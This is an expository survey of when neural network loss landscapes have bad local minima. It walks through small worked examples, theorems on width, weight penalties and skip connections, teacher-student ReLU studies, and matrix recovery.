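3. A derivative that is zero in several directions is also zero in the direction of their sum. By universal approximation, sums of these functions come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, so the derivative is zero in all directions.
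4. That can happen only if z already equals the target, which contradicts the assumption that the target is not affine.

For squared loss on a finite dataset, this means some neuron's output is correlated with the affine fit's errors. In the V-shaped example, those errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, and ReLU(x) is correlated with them. Adding ReLU(x)/3 to the flat line lowers the summed squared error from 2/3 to 5/9.

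The correction sg can be as small as we like, so some better functions are arbitrarily close to z. But to compute one of them, a neuron has to switch on for some examples and off for others, which may require a large change in its weights.

### How bad the minima can be

Multiplying the labels in the V-shaped example by c changes the loss at the bad minimum from 2/3 to 2c²/3, while the global minimum stays at zero. A bad minimum can therefore have arbitrarily high loss, but only in a weak sense, since changing the units of the labels would have the same effect.

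Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, proves a stronger result that also covers the distance between the network's outputs at the bad minimum and at the global one, measured as a fraction of the size of the outputs at the global minimum. For networks of any depth whose activations have straight stretches, suitable labels bring this relative distance as close to 1 as desired (or above it) and make the gap in loss as large as desired. If the straight stretches are sloping, the proof requires more than d + 1 examples and layers that are not too narrow. For the V-shaped data, the relative distance is about 0.58, whatever the value of c. If the labels are 4, −6 and 4 instead, the best line is still flat at 2/3 and two neurons can still fit the data exactly, but the summed squared error at the bad minimum is about 67 and the relative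 distance is 0.99.

Christof's theorem also guarantees a bad minimum for a wider range of labels when the network is more expressive. Let Θ be the largest fraction, over all possible labels, of the labels' squared size that the network cannot fit. Split the labels into their best affine fit and a remainder. The theorem guarantees a bad minimum whenever the remainder is more than √(Θ/(1 − Θ)) times as large as the affine part. If Θ is 1/2, the guarantee applies when the remainder is larger than the affine part. If the network can fit any labels, Θ is zero and the guarantee applies to all labels that are not affine.

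### Penalties on large weights

Training objectives often include a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. This penalty discourages the large biases that keep ReLU neurons on one side of their bend. In the V-shaped example, applying it to every parameter except the output bias a removes the original bad minimum. Wherever both neurons are active on every example, shrinking the hidden biases and adjusting a to compensate lowers the penalty without changing the outputs, so there is no local minimum in that region.

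Another bad minimum remains in the region where both output weights are positive and each neuron is off at x = −1 and on at x = 1. In this region, the output at 0 can't be lower than the output at −1, although the label at 0 is lower by 1, so the squared errors on those two examples total at least 1/2. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squares, the lowest value of the objective in this region is about 0.51. The network reaches it at an interior point, with both hidden biases at zero and the hidden and output weights at about 0.49. The exact fit |x| has a value of only 0.04.

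A penalty can also create a bad local minimum where there was none. The three-layer linear objective (1 − uvw)² has no bad local minima, and the origin is a degenerate saddle. Adding the penalty 0.1(u² + v² + w²) turns the origin into a local minimum with value 1, because uvw is much smaller than the penalty near the origin and every small step away raises the objective. The penalized objective is lower elsewhere, about 0.29 at u = v = w = 0.96.

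Christof proves that nonlinear networks have the same problem. He assumes twice-differentiable activations of common types and more than (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 examples, and his penalties include the sum of squares and the sum of absolute values. For some combinations of labels and penalty strength, the point where all parameters are zero is a bad local minimum, and its loss can exceed the best value by any amount. Bad minima also occur throughout an open set of such combinations, so a slight change to the labels or the strength need not remove them. Making the penalty stronger has a drawback too, because at every strength there are non-zero labels for which the all-zero network is the unique global minimum, so the penalised network learns nothing from them. Some strength may still work for a particular dataset, but these results show that adding such a penalty is not a general solution.

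For two-layer ReLU networks, a penalty on large weights may even make good minima harder to reach. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) count the regions of parameter space in which each neuron's pattern of activity is fixed. They cite an earlier result by Karhadkar and colleagues for n examples with d inputs. Without a penalty, a width of roughly n/d is enough to keep bad stationary points out of all but a small fraction of regions, at least where the loss is differentiable. With the penalty, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues show that a width of roughly the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ makes nearly every region contain a global minimum and no bad one, and that some datasets require a width of this order. For 100 examples with ten inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, that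 is 10²⁰ neurons instead of ten. The penalty increases the required width because a wide network can fit the data in many ways, but few of them also have the smallest possible weights.

### How often training meets them

An existence theorem doesn't give the probability that training ends at a bad minimum. That probability depends on the volume of starting points from which descent leads to the set of bad minima, and the theorems don't bound this volume. Knowing that the set has dimension m − d − 1 helps little, because the dimension doesn't determine that volume.

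In the V-shaped example, a hidden neuron with weight w and bias b is off on all three examples when b < −|w|. This has probability 1/4 if all the hidden weights and biases are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If all H neurons are off at the start, their weights receive no gradient, and training can only move the output bias to 2/3. This happens with probability 4⁻ᴴ, which is 1/16 for two neurons and less than 10⁻¹² for twenty. It never happens if the biases start at zero, as they often do in practice, because every neuron is then on at either −1 or 1. Training may still end at other bad minima, so these figures are only lower bounds on the chance of failure.

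Training can fail from a deliberately bad start. Christof and Kowalczyk cite experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, who started a deep network near a minimum of the affine kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found that gradient-based training failed. A single ReLU neuron can fail from a less contrived start. The 2026 paper *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* gives an example with two inputs that point in partly opposite directions. It proves that if the neuron starts out inactive on one example and active on the other, it never becomes active on the first and never fits it, provided that the steps are small enough and the inputs' lengths meet a condition.

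Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, study two-layer ReLU networks in the teacher-student setting with Gaussian inputs. They find that the local minima of the population objective attract stochastic gradient descent when it uses each example once, and that adding neurons makes descent less likely to end at a bad minimum. But Boursier and colleagues warn against judging the risk by how few regions contain bad minima, because regions differ in size and descent doesn't reach them at random. They show that training on the penalised objective from small initial weights can still converge to a bad minimum, one that fits the data exactly with few active neurons but larger weights than necessary.

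## Does making the network wider remove bad local minima?

Most of the bad minima described so far involve a single neuron, a narrow network or an activation that is linear over some interval, but wide networks with smooth activations can have them too. For 24 years, a published theorem appeared to rule this out. In *On the Local Minima Free Condition of Back-Propagation Learning* (1995), Xiao-Hu Yu and Guo-An Chen claimed that, for squared loss and one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, every local minimum is global if there are at least as many hidden neurons as training examples and some input coordinate takes a different value on each example. Ding and colleagues show that this claim is false. They report that a survey had treated it as one of the main results in the field, and that later researchers had conjectured a version for deep networks.

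### Why the claim was plausible

With n examples and H ≥ n hidden neurons, the neurons' outputs on the examples form an H × n matrix. If this matrix has rank n, some choice of output weights fits the labels exactly. With the hidden weights fixed, the loss is convex in the output weights, so moving them in a straight line towards the exact fit lowers the loss from the first step. A point where the rank is n therefore can't be a bad local minimum. For sigmoid neurons, the hidden weights that give a lower rank form a set of measure zero, so almost any small change to those weights restores full rank.

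But this argument doesn't rule out bad minima at the low-rank points. The nudge may raise the loss slightly, and the descent that follows may have to move far from the starting point before the loss drops below its original value.

An instance of Ding and colleagues' construction needs only three examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 0, 1 and 0. Every sigmoid neuron has an input weight of 0 and a bias of −1, so it outputs about 0.27 on every example. The output weights are positive and add up to about 1.24, so the network outputs 1/3 everywhere, with a summed squared error of 2/3.

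The earlier convexity argument for two sigmoid neurons works here for any number of neurons. As long as the output weights stay positive, small changes can't raise the output at 0 above the average of the outputs at −1 and 1, so the point is a local minimum. It is a bad local minimum whenever the network has three or more neurons, because a network that wide can fit the labels exactly.

Extra width does reduce how far the weights must move to escape this minimum. The loss can fall once one output weight turns negative and that neuron's input weight moves away from 0. If the neurons share the total of 1.24 equally, an output weight must change by 0.41 to reach zero in a network of three neurons, but by only 0.0012 in a network of 1,000.

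### Choosing the labels last

Checking for a local minimum usually means computing the Hessian, which is unwieldy for a deep network. Ding and colleagues work with the outputs instead. Let ŷ be the vector of the network's outputs on the n examples, y the vector of labels, and Δ = ŷ − y. If a small change in the weights moves the outputs to ŷ′, the summed squared error changes by

‖ŷ′ − ŷ‖² + 2⟨Δ, ŷ′ − ŷ⟩,

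where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The first term is never negative, so the point is a local minimum if ⟨Δ, ŷ′ − ŷ⟩ ≥ 0 for every small change. The labels enter only through Δ. One can therefore fix the weights, work out how the outputs can move, solve for a Δ that makes every such move unhelpful, and set y = ŷ − Δ.

Suppose that there is one input, and that every neuron has input weight 0, bias a and a positive output weight. Changing a neuron's bias by β and its input weight by ω changes its output at x by approximately

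σ′(a)(β + ωx) + ½σ″(a)(β + ωx)².

The constant and linear parts of this change can have either sign, but the coefficient of x² always has the sign of σ″(a). Writing 1, x and x² for the vectors of these values over the examples, Δ must satisfy two equations and an inequality:

⟨Δ, 1⟩ = 0, ⟨Δ, x⟩ = 0, σ″(a)⟨Δ, x²⟩ > 0.

For the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with a = −1, one solution is Δ = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), which gives the labels 0, 1 and 0. With d input features, Δ must also be orthogonal to the product of every pair of different features, and the square of each feature gives one inequality. In total, there are 1 + d(d + 3)/2 conditions, which have a solution if the vectors involved are linearly independent. This requires more than d(d + 3)/2 examples. In deeper networks, Ding and colleagues choose the weights and biases so that every neuron receives the same input a, and the same directions then recur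 in every layer.

### The exact conditions

Ding and colleagues prove two theorems for smooth activations and generic inputs (all inputs outside a set of measure zero).

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Any number | One |
| Width | At least 2 in the last hidden layer | At least n |
| Activation | Twice differentiable near some a, with σ(a), σ′(a) and σ″(a) all non-zero | Sigmoid |
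| Inputs | Generic, with n ≥ 3 and n > d(d + 3)/2 | Generic, with d = 1 and n ≥ 6 |
| Labels that give a bad minimum | Some, in a set of measure zero | A set of positive measure |

Theorem 1 refutes the 1995 claim, which was supposed to hold for all labels. The theorem's condition on the activation covers the sigmoid and most other smooth activations in use. Ding and colleagues consider the condition on n mild because datasets often have more than d² examples, but it excludes some familiar datasets. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784-pixel images, the condition requires more than 308,504 examples, and the training set has 60,000.

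A more serious limitation of Theorem 1 is that the labels must satisfy the equations exactly. If the labels in the three-point example are 0, 1 and 0.1, then ⟨Δ, x⟩ is no longer zero for a constant output, and a slight tilt of the output lowers the loss. Noisy real labels would almost never satisfy the equations.

Theorem 3 removes this objection in a narrower setting. Its proof starts from a network with one neuron and a strict local minimum that persists under any sufficiently small change to the data. It then splits the neuron into many with the same input weight and bias. Let z = wx + b be the neuron's input and v its output weight. Δ must be orthogonal to σ(z), σ′(z), σ′(z)x and σ″(z)x, and must have a positive inner product with vσ″(z) and vσ″(z)x². Orthogonality to the first three vectors makes the gradient zero. The other three conditions ensure that shifting or tilting z moves the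 outputs away from the labels to second order. These six vectors can be linearly independent only if there are at least six examples.

Some combination of conditions might still exclude bad minima. Ding and colleagues mention that their theorems leave open the case of a five-layer sigmoid network with randomly perturbed labels. They also point out that their result doesn't imply that wide networks are hard to train, and other researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in very wide ones.

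### Two examples and three

The construction can't work with two examples, because a Δ orthogonal to both (1, 1) and (x₁, x₂) must be zero when x₁ ≠ x₂. Ding and colleagues proved that two examples produce no bad minima when the network has at least two hidden neurons and the activation is analytic, is non-zero at 0 and never has zero slope. The sigmoid meets these conditions. With three examples, bad minima appear at any width for almost all nonlinear activations. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the one- and two-example cases as misleading.

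### What width does remove

The network can leave the three-point minimum along a path on which the loss never increases. First, all the output weight moves onto one neuron, with the total kept at 1.24, so the output stays at 1/3. The other neurons then have no effect on the output, so their hidden weights can change until the matrix of hidden outputs has rank three. The output weights can then move in a straight line to an exact fit. After a fraction s of that last step, the loss is (2/3)(1 − s)², so it falls to zero.

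A bad minimum of this kind is like a terrace on a hillside:

```
 \                              \
  \                              \       __
   \_______                       \_____/  \
           \                                \
            \      /                         \      /
             \____/                           \____/

   terrace                        basin
```

In both drawings, the points on the raised flat stretch are bad local minima. On the left, a path can follow the flat stretch and then go down. On the right, every path to the bottom must first go up over the lip, so the flat stretch lies in a bad valley.

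Making a network wide enough removes bad valleys, which are regions where every path to a global minimum must raise the loss, but it does not rule out bad local minima in flat regions. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proves that a network with one hidden layer of at least n neurons has no bad valleys on n examples, for any continuous activation and any convex loss.

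*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves the same for deep networks with leaky ReLU if one hidden layer has at least n neurons and each layer after it is narrower than the one before. The proof follows much the same path as the escape from the three-point minimum, setting the output weights of redundant neurons to zero and then changing their biases. For ordinary ReLU, the theorem requires at least n neurons in every hidden layer. With leaky ReLU and 2n neurons in the first layer, the points below any given loss form a single connected region, so there is only one valley. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) reduces 2n to n + 1 and states that n is not enough.

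*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* rules out bad basins for networks of any depth with any continuous activation, and requires n neurons only in the last hidden layer. It defines a bad basin as a bounded region where the loss is lower than at every point just outside it. It also shows that n − 1 neurons can be too few. For any n distinct inputs on a line, there are labels and a network with n − 1 hidden neurons that has a strict bad local minimum, where the loss is lower than at every other nearby point.

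Layers this wide exist. According to the same paper, ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, and the widest layers of two image networks, VGG and Inception, have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons. But these are not the last hidden layers, and when the wide layer comes earlier, the theorem also requires monotone activations and later layers that never get wider.

These theorems are easy to mistake for the false claim of 1995. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces its version by saying that spurious local minima do not exist, although the proposition is about valleys. Nguyen says that the theorems do not rule out non-strict bad minima, and that gradient descent can still fail from a bad starting point. Conversely, a function with no bad minima can still have bad valleys. For example, a curve might have a single dip to zero, rise to a hump on each side,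 and then fall forever towards a height of 1/2. Its only local minimum is global, but each tail is a bad valley. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) therefore treats the two properties as independent.

The guarantees also require a finite dataset. On n examples, a neuron's outputs form a list of n numbers, and n neurons are enough to span all such lists. For a continuous distribution of inputs and a non-polynomial activation, the corresponding space has infinitely many dimensions, so no finite number of neurons can span it. Venturi and colleagues prove that with at least two inputs and activations such as ReLU or the sigmoid, for every width there is a data distribution whose population objective has a bad valley. The valley fills a region of positive volume, and both its excess loss and the increase in loss needed to leave it can be arbitrarily large.

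These are worst cases, and Venturi and colleagues show that random starts usually avoid those with high loss. For a ReLU network with random hidden weights and a sufficiently regular target, changing only the output weights can very probably bring the loss to within roughly 1/H of the lowest possible without ever increasing it along the way.

### A minimum that persists at every width

Venturi and colleagues choose their distribution to suit the width. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, give a single problem that has a bad minimum at every width. It is a teacher-student problem with two Gaussian inputs and ReLU neurons without biases. The teacher has three neurons of strength 1, pointing at 0°, 150° and 240°. (A neuron's strength is its output weight times the length of its input weight vector.)

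A student with three neurons has a strict bad minimum when its neurons are at about 320°, 190° and 65° with strengths of 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60. The fit is still good, with a mean squared error of about 0.4 per cent of the mean square of the teacher's output.

Zimmermann and colleagues construct the same minimum in a wider student by replacing the neuron at 65° with several copies that share its strength. Splitting a neuron can turn a minimum into a saddle, so they have to show that the result is still a minimum. Let R(γ) be the rate at which the loss rises when a new neuron pointing at angle γ gains strength. At the three-neuron minimum, R and its slope are zero at each student angle. The curvature of R is positive at 65°, so by Jensen's inequality, copies spread slightly around that angle never give a lower loss than a single neuron at their average angle. Therefore, no small change to the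 wider student lowers the loss.

The extra neurons would help if they pointed elsewhere. At this minimum, the loss equals −½ times the sum of R over the teacher's three angles. The loss is positive, so R must be negative at one or more of these angles, and a neuron that gained strength there would lower the loss immediately. The local minimum remains in wider networks, but a student with four or more neurons can leave it without increasing the loss by moving the strength of one copy onto another, rotating the now idle neuron to that angle and letting it grow.

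Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, in two dimensions, at any critical point where all the student's strengths are positive, its neurons point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons. This teacher has three neurons, so even a student with 1,000 neurons would have at most six directions at such a point.

### What a linear skip connection changes

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the network's output, so that part of the input's effect bypasses the hidden layer. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that learning b along with the other weights removes the bad minima described above. The proof begins with the identity

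max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2,

which splits each ReLU neuron into a V-shaped part and a linear part. Let sᵢ and wᵢ be the strengths and unit directions of the student's neurons, and tₖ and vₖ those of the teacher's. The V-shaped part of a network takes the same value at x and −x, while the linear part changes sign. Under a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the two are therefore uncorrelated, and the loss (half the mean squared error) is a sum:

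L = L_V + ⅛‖Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ − Σₖ tₖvₖ‖²,

where L_V is the loss that remains if every ReLU(z) becomes |z|/2. Without a skip connection, the same neurons have to reduce both terms. With one, b can cancel any linear mismatch, and only L_V is left to minimise. At the three-neuron minimum above, the linear term accounts for less than 3 per cent of the loss, but without that term the minimum disappears.

The effect is easiest to see with one input. Let the teacher be ReLU(x) and the student s·ReLU(−x), which is zero wherever the teacher is positive. The loss is (s² + 1)/4, so the student settles at s = 0 with a loss of 1/4, and small changes to its input weight don't reduce it. Adding a skip connection bx allows an exact fit at s = 1 and b = 1, because ReLU(−x) + x = ReLU(x).

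If the teacher's output weights are positive, its directions lie in a plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the theorem guarantees that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. A V-shaped neuron has the same output for w and −w, so in the plane each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin. Zimmermann and colleagues show that at a bad minimum, the student's and teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle. This is impossible for a wider student because alternating requires equal numbers of each. For a student of equal width, they construct a direction in which the curvature of L_V is negative, so the point is not a minimum. Generative AI did much of the work of finding the proofs, which have been verified with the proof checker Lean.

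Zimmermann and colleagues expect that the planar restriction can be removed, but the alternation argument has no known counterpart in higher dimensions. The theorem does not cover minima with negative student output weights or networks with more than one hidden layer. Its extension to finite samples covers only points that are lowest within a ball of fixed radius, and a smaller radius requires a sample that represents the Gaussian distribution more accurately.

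A skip connection doesn't remove bad minima in general. The three-point sigmoid example still has one after a skip connection is added, because adding a multiple of x raises the output at one end by as much as it lowers the output at the other. The average of the two end outputs is unchanged, so no small change to the weights can raise the output at 0 above that average or bring the loss below 2/3.

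## Do well-behaved data remove bad local minima?

Many of the bad minima described so far depend on a handful of inputs and labels chosen to produce them, but bad minima can also exist when the inputs come from a smooth, symmetric distribution and the network can fit the labels exactly. The usual test case is the teacher-student setting with Gaussian inputs. By 2017, several papers had proved that descent succeeds in special cases, such as a single neuron or a start close to the solution, but Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that the full problem has bad local minima.

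Their teacher has k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The student has n ReLU neurons, and each network's output is the plain sum of its neurons' outputs. The population objective F, half the mean squared difference between the two outputs, is a sum of terms with a known formula. If θ is the angle between w and v, then

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (‖w‖‖v‖ / 2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

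so a computer can evaluate F and its derivatives without sampling. Finding the points where the gradient is exactly zero is much harder, and Safran and Shamir knew of no formula for them.

### Trapping a minimum with a computer

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it almost stopped, and then proved that a true local minimum lies close to the stopping point p. Suppose that the gradient at p has length at most ε, that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is λ > 0, and that the third derivative in any direction is at most B near p. By Taylor's theorem, the value of F at distance t from p, in any direction, is at least

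F(p) + t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

The bracket is negative when t is very small, because of ε, and when t is large, because of B. If ε is small enough, the bracket is positive for a range of t in between. If a ball around p has a radius r in that range, F is higher everywhere on its surface than at its centre. The ball must therefore contain a local minimum, like the minimum-containing sets in the single-neuron construction of Auer and colleagues. F changes very little over a distance r, so the minimum is bad if F(p) is well above zero.

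For six teacher and six student neurons, λ is at least 0.0047, r is about 10⁻⁷ and the loss at the minimum is at least 0.025. Rounding errors could invalidate such a proof, so Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with arithmetic whose digits are guaranteed to be correct. For the smallest eigenvalue, which took the most work, they computed an approximation in ordinary arithmetic and then bounded its error.

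The theorem covers students and teachers of equal size from 6 to 20 neurons, and students with one extra neuron when the teacher has 8 or 10 to 19 neurons. Adding input dimensions doesn't remove the minimum, because padding the weight vectors with zeros preserves it. Choosing the teacher at random doesn't remove it either, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and a small enough change to the teacher leaves F higher on the surface of the ball than at its centre.

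### How often descent gets stuck

Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes, up to 20 neurons, from a standard random initialisation.

| Teacher neurons | Runs ending at a bad minimum, equal student | Average loss at those minima | Runs ending at a bad minimum, one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
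| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.033 | not run |

With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. When the student network had two or more extra neurons, no run ended at a bad minimum, although the largest student had only 20 neurons.

Although descent usually fails to recover the teacher, the bad minima it reaches are fairly good fits. The best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.17k for k neurons, which is 1.02 for six neurons and 3.41 for twenty. The bad minima therefore account for about 97.5 per cent of the variance in the teacher's output for six neurons and 99 per cent for twenty. They also fit much better than the best affine function, whose loss is about 0.27 for six neurons and 0.91 for twenty.

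### One neuron the wrong way round

Three of the 1,000 runs with six neurons ended at a bad minimum, and all three found the same one, up to relabelling. If teacher neuron j responds only to input j, with weight 1, the student's weights there are:

```
             x1      x2      x3      x4      x5      x6
neuron 1   -0.60    0.22    0.22    0.22    0.22    0.22
neuron 2    0.31    0.99   -0.05   -0.05   -0.05   -0.05
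neuron 3    0.31   -0.05    0.99   -0.05   -0.05   -0.05
neuron 4    0.31   -0.05   -0.05    0.99   -0.05   -0.05
neuron 5    0.31   -0.05   -0.05   -0.05    0.99   -0.05
neuron 6    0.31   -0.05   -0.05   -0.05   -0.05    0.99
```

Five neurons nearly match their teachers, and the first points away from the teacher neuron it should match. Splitting ReLU into its V-shaped and linear parts again helps to explain why this arrangement is stable. A fully reversed neuron would output ReLU(−x₁) = |x₁|/2 − x₁/2, which has the right V-shaped part but a linear part with the wrong sign. The other five neurons compensate by each having a weight of 0.31 on x₁. Across all six neurons, the weights on x₁ add up to 0.94 and the weights on each other input add up to 1.01, whereas the teacher's add up to 1 for every input. To turn the first neuron around, the other five would have to reduce their weights on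 x₁ at the same time, and the loss would rise along the way.

Huang and colleagues call this effect compensation, and find that it also allows minima with several reversed neurons. Compensation depends on the other neurons being free to adjust. Minima of this type cannot exist if the student's weight vectors must stay perpendicular and of fixed length. However, training under that constraint was slow and had not settled after 12 million steps.

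### Families of minima

The repeated entries in the six-neuron matrix are a sign of symmetry. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, use this symmetry to replace the computer search with formulas. Relabelling the student's neurons or the inputs leaves F unchanged. The global minimum, where student and teacher weights are equal, stays the same whenever neurons and inputs are relabelled in the same way. The six-neuron minimum stays the same only if that relabelling also leaves number 1 in place. In Arjevani and Field's experiments, bad minima were generally less symmetric than the global minima but still highly symmetric.

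The symmetry reduces the number of unknowns. Whatever the number of inputs d, a weight matrix with one odd neuron has only five distinct entries, so Arjevani and Field could solve five equations instead of d² and write the solution as a series in powers of 1/√d. They did this for several families with d teacher and d student neurons:

| Reversed neurons | Loss for large d |
|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 0 |
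| 1 | 0.297/d |
| 2 | 0.595/d |
| 3 | 0.892/d |
| All, all but one, or all but two | tends to ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.182 |

Each of the first few reversed neurons adds about 0.3/d to the loss. For d = 20 that is 0.015 per neuron, so the average loss of 0.033 in Safran and Shamir's runs suggests about two reversed neurons. There are also many minima, even if we count students that differ only in the order of their neurons as one. For example, any two of the d neurons can be the reversed pair, which gives d(d − 1)/2 different functions.

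The formulas still make sense when d is not a whole number, and the family with one reversed neuron changes from saddles to minima at d ≈ 5.71, which agrees with Safran and Shamir's finding that bad minima first appear at six neurons. For two teacher and two student neurons, the smallest interesting case, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) aims to classify every stationary point with non-zero student weights as a global minimum or a saddle. It also explains why both student neurons first turn toward the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons. That direction is best while the weights are small, but the student can't match the teacher if both its neurons stay there.

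Bad minima are hard to tell from global minima by their curvature. Arjevani and Field prove that the Hessian eigenvalues at these bad minima differ from those at the global minimum only by terms that shrink like 1/√d.

A minimum can exist without training finding it. In *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani (2023) calls the minima whose loss stays near 0.182 "hidden", because standard gradient methods with the usual random initialisation never end at them. The loss at a random start is far higher, so starting below these minima can't be why training misses them. Arjevani finds that the curves leaving a minimum in the directions where the loss rises least have a different symmetry at hidden minima than at the others. That symmetry depends on small corrections to the eigenvalues that earlier calculations left out. This distinguishes the two kinds of minima but doesn't yet explain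 why descent misses the hidden ones.

### What one or two extra neurons do

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of the benefit of a slightly wider student. Splitting one neuron at a bad minimum into two that point the same way and add up to the original leaves the output unchanged and the gradient zero. Moving the two halves apart in opposite directions then affects, to leading order, only inputs near the boundary where the neuron switches on, and there it can only raise the output. If the student's output is on average too low near that boundary, the loss falls, so the former minimum has become a saddle.

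They prove that at least one neuron in any bad minimum has this property if the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k. In the six-neuron example the sum is 5.98, just under the limit of 6. They couldn't prove that every minimum meets the length condition, but every minimum they found did. They did 500 runs for each size they tested between 6 and 100. At all of the minima they found, splitting any one neuron gave a saddle.

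When the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the objective has positive curvature in every direction around each global minimum. This is no longer true if the student has even one extra neuron. Near any global minimum where no neuron is zero, there are then points arbitrarily close by with negative curvature in some direction. Safran and colleagues show that such points are rare, in the sense that the curvature along the line back to the minimum is positive for most directions of approach.

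Splitting accounts for the old minima, but a wider network can have new ones. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that one extra neuron turns the minimum with every neuron reversed into a saddle. It takes two extra neurons to do the same to the family of minima with one odd neuron. With only one, a modified version of that family remains a minimum for d ≥ 8. This matches the smallest such case that Safran and Shamir found, which has eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. In that example, two student neurons point away from the same teacher neuron, with weights of −0.19 and −0.49 on its input. Adding neurons hardly changes the loss at these points but creates directions in which it falls. Arjevani and Field warn that families with more reversed neurons may remain minima even with two extra neurons.

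Huang and colleagues found that some do. They derived equations for the overlaps between student and teacher weights and followed them from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
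| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With two extra neurons, 36 of the 10,000 runs still ended at bad minima. Safran and Shamir found none at this size, but they used a tenth as many runs and a different random initialisation. Huang and colleagues report that the remaining bad minima are not split or padded versions of those in the narrower network, so an analysis that starts from that network would miss them. The exact success rate is uncertain because, in another table in their paper comparing training methods, plain gradient descent reaches the global minimum in only 77.5 per cent of runs with 19 student neurons.

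A row of zeros in such a table doesn't carry over to other teachers. The teachers here have perpendicular weight vectors. The teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues has three weight vectors in a plane, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and it gives a bad minimum at every student width.

### From the population to a finite sample

These results all concern the population objective F, but Safran and Shamir's bad minima have counterparts in the empirical objective. On the surface of a small ball around each bad minimum, F exceeds its value at the centre by some margin. With enough examples, the empirical objective differs from F by less than half that margin throughout the ball, so it also has a local minimum inside.

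The absence of bad minima is harder to transfer, because a tiny ripple can create a new minimum while hardly changing the values of the function. One also has to control slopes and curvatures. Wang and colleagues describe the usual strategy for smooth losses, which is to prove that the population objective is benign and then show that the empirical gradient and Hessian are close to the population ones everywhere in the relevant region. The second step works as follows:

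- Where the population gradient is clearly non-zero, the empirical gradient is non-zero too, so there is no critical point.
- Near a strict saddle, the empirical Hessian has a negative eigenvalue too, so there is no local minimum.
- Near a global minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the empirical objective is convex and has at most one minimum.

The finite-sample result of Zimmermann and colleagues is limited to a fixed radius because they compare only the values of the two objectives, and this comparison can't rule out narrow dips.

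### Uneven measurements

Low-rank matrix recovery shows how close the two objectives may have to be. The task in its simplest form is to find an unknown matrix Z = zzᵀ from some weighted sums of its entries, by minimising the squared differences between the measurements of xxᵀ and those of Z. If the measurements captured every entry equally, the objective would be ‖xxᵀ − Z‖², which is benign. The restricted isometry constant δ says how far they are from this ideal. After rescaling, the measurements multiply the squared size of any low-rank matrix by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. An earlier theorem guarantees a benign objective if δ < 1/5. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, give a 2 × 2 example with δ = 1/2 for which the objective works out as

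f(x₁, x₂) = 2(x₁² − 1)² + 8x₁²x₂² − 2x₂² + 2x₂⁴.

The global minima are at (±1, 0), where f = 0. At (0, 1/√2), f = 3/2, the gradient is zero, and the curvature is 0 along x₁ and 8 along x₂. This point is a degenerate saddle, because the objective equals 3/2 − 6x₁⁴ along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁² and so falls on either side of the point. Zhang and colleagues call it a spurious local minimum, and report that stochastic gradient descent failed in 12.1 per cent of 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. The objective falls so slowly along the curve that the failed runs may only have needed more steps. If the measurement of the off-diagonal entry is slightly stronger, so that the coefficient 8 becomes 10, the curvature along x₁ is 2 and the point is a true bad minimum, with δ = 0.6. Any coefficient above 8 also makes it a bad minimum, so δ can be as close to 1/2 as desired.

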